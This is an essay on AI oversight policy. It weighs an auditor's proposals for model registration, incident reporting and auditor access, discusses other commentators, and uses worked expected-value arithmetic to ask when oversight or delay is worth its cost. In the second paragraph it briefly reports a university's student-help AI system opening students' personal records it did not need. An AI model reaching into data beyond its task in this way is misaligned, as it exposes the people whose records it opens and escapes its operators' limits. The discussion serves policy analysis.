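In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026), an AI auditor, accepts that competition makes AI hard to restrain but still wants oversight. She argues that a pause probably won't come because no company or country can risk stopping first. (The short pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that she overstates this.) She proposes three requirements that wouldn't force anyone to slow down: developers would have to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a fixed legal deadline, and give independent auditors access to their testing environments as well as their released products.

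August gives a small example from her own work. A university hired her to check an AI system that answered students' questions about things like the academic calendar. She found that it had started opening students' personal records, which it didn't need. The engineers fixed the fault but made no official record of it, because no rule required one. The European Union's duty to report serious incidents wouldn't have applied, since the system wasn't high-risk and had done no harm. August calls this a near miss and thinks a reporting system should catch such cases because the next one may be worse.

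August has a professional interest in audits, but a more serious objection is that information helps only if somebody can act on it. A developer might report a dangerous fault and release the model anyway. Other people could still use the report: a hospital could change its settings, a customer could cancel a contract, and an injured person could take the report to court.

Her registration duty would also miss models behind the frontier. Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover open models and AI agents too, and note that people had downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Such a rule would cover more of the risk but would be much harder to enforce.

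The United States has moved partway towards August's plan. In October, according to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, though a White House instruction is weaker than the legal deadline August wants. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

Wolf would attempt more than August, although he expects regulation to fail. He argues in The Irish Times that a democracy is a shared project, so citizens may decide about dangerous technologies without being experts. He is especially concerned about accountability. A criminal chief executive can go to prison, but Wolf sees no equivalent for an AI program that runs a company. A policy that will probably fail can still be worth recommending, just as it is sensible for doctors to offer a very sick patient a treatment that works one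 time in three.

### When oversight is worth its cost

Invented numbers show how likely success has to be. Suppose AI would cause expected harm of 100 without oversight. Oversight costs 10 whether or not it works. If it works, it halves the harm. If it fails, it adds 5, perhaps because the public feels safer than it is. If *p* is the chance that oversight works, the expected loss is:

10 + *p* × 50 + (1 − *p*) × 105 = 115 − 55*p*

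The loss with oversight is below 100 if *p*, the chance that oversight works, is above 15 ÷ 55, or about 27%. Wolf could therefore put that chance at one in three and still be right to try. If the expected harm is only 10, the loss with oversight is 25 − 10*p*. Doing nothing is then better whatever the value of *p*, because the loss would be 15 even if oversight were certain to work, compared with 10 from doing nothing.

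Now suppose AI spreads to more people. Regulators can reach fewer of them, which lowers *p*, but more of them may misuse it, which raises the harm:

| | Expected harm without oversight | Chance that oversight works | Expected loss with oversight | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated AI** | 100 | 40% | 93 | Oversight |
| **Dispersed AI** | 200 | 20% | 194 | Oversight |
| **Dispersed AI that is harder to police** | 200 | 10% | 204.5 | No oversight |
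| **Dispersed AI that is fairly harmless** | 10 | 20% | 23 | No oversight |

Someone who knows only that AI has become harder to control can't tell which of the last three rows applies. If the harm doubles while the chance of success halves, the decision barely changes, because it depends mostly on the product of the two.

Bostrom's figure of one person in a million who would want to destroy civilisation suggests how that product might change as a weapon spreads. When the number of people who can use the weapon grows from a thousand to 100,000, the chance that at least one of them wants to destroy civilisation increases almost a hundredfold. From ten million people to a billion, that chance hardly increases because it is already close to certainty. If a single attack would do most of the damage, the weapon's spread strengthens the case for oversight mainly at the beginning. Later, oversight's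 chance of success keeps falling while the expected harm can hardly grow.

Suppose August's lighter form of oversight costs 2, removes 10% of the harm if it works and adds 1 if it fails. With expected harm of 100, it needs the same 27% chance of success as the heavier form. It is more likely to reach that threshold, because a developer can report an incident without giving up a model.

### What a delay is worth

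Oversight may also delay a danger without preventing it. Bostrom thinks it can help to "buy a little time" even if people will eventually develop every dangerous technology. A new weapon may require specialised equipment and training for its first few years. During that time, laboratories could screen the small number of people able to use it, and everyone else could prepare.

Suppose again that the expected harm is 100, but that better defences would cut it by 20% for each year a dangerous model is delayed. A two-year delay then reduces the harm by 36, to 64. Assuming the same downsides as before, oversight is worthwhile if its chance of working is above 15 ÷ 41, or about 37%. If nobody uses the time to improve defences, the delay only postpones the harm.

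Delay also postpones AI's benefits. If those benefits are worth 15 a year, a two-year delay means losing 30 and leaves a net saving of 6, so oversight is never worthwhile. The loss would be smaller if, as Buterin believes, delaying AI by a year would delay science by much less than a year.

### The charge of defeatism

Some advocates of oversight say that predicting failure helps to cause it. In an interview for Carnegie Council, Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, rejects the idea that AI is inevitable and says that technology reflects deliberate human decisions. Hirschman describes a similar case from before and after the First World War, when many writers scorned the masses and parliaments. He says it is easy to argue in hindsight that these writers share the blame for the end of democracy in Italy and Germany, and that, if so, they made the most striking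 self-fulfilling prophecy in history.

Beliefs can affect oversight in a similar way. Suppose oversight has a 60% chance of working if most lawmakers give it money and staff, but only 20% if they don't. With the original figures, oversight is worth supporting if its chance of working is above 27%. Lawmakers will therefore support it if most of them expect 60% and withhold funding if most expect 20%, and either expectation will turn out to be correct.

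Calling pessimists about oversight defeatist is fair only where the outcome depends on what people believe. Pessimism can affect budgets, laws and treaties, but it doesn't change the number of model copies already on private computers. Calling someone a defeatist also doesn't show that their estimate is wrong, and a government that ignores accurate pessimists may waste money on an agency that could not have succeeded.

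Zvi Mowshowitz suggests asking whether a pause would be desirable before asking how to achieve one. People who start with feasibility may never find out whether they want a pause enough to work for it. Wolf treats the questions separately, as he wants a treaty but doubts that he will get one. But a prominent columnist who tells his readers that regulation will probably fail may slightly reduce its chances, even while he urges them to try.
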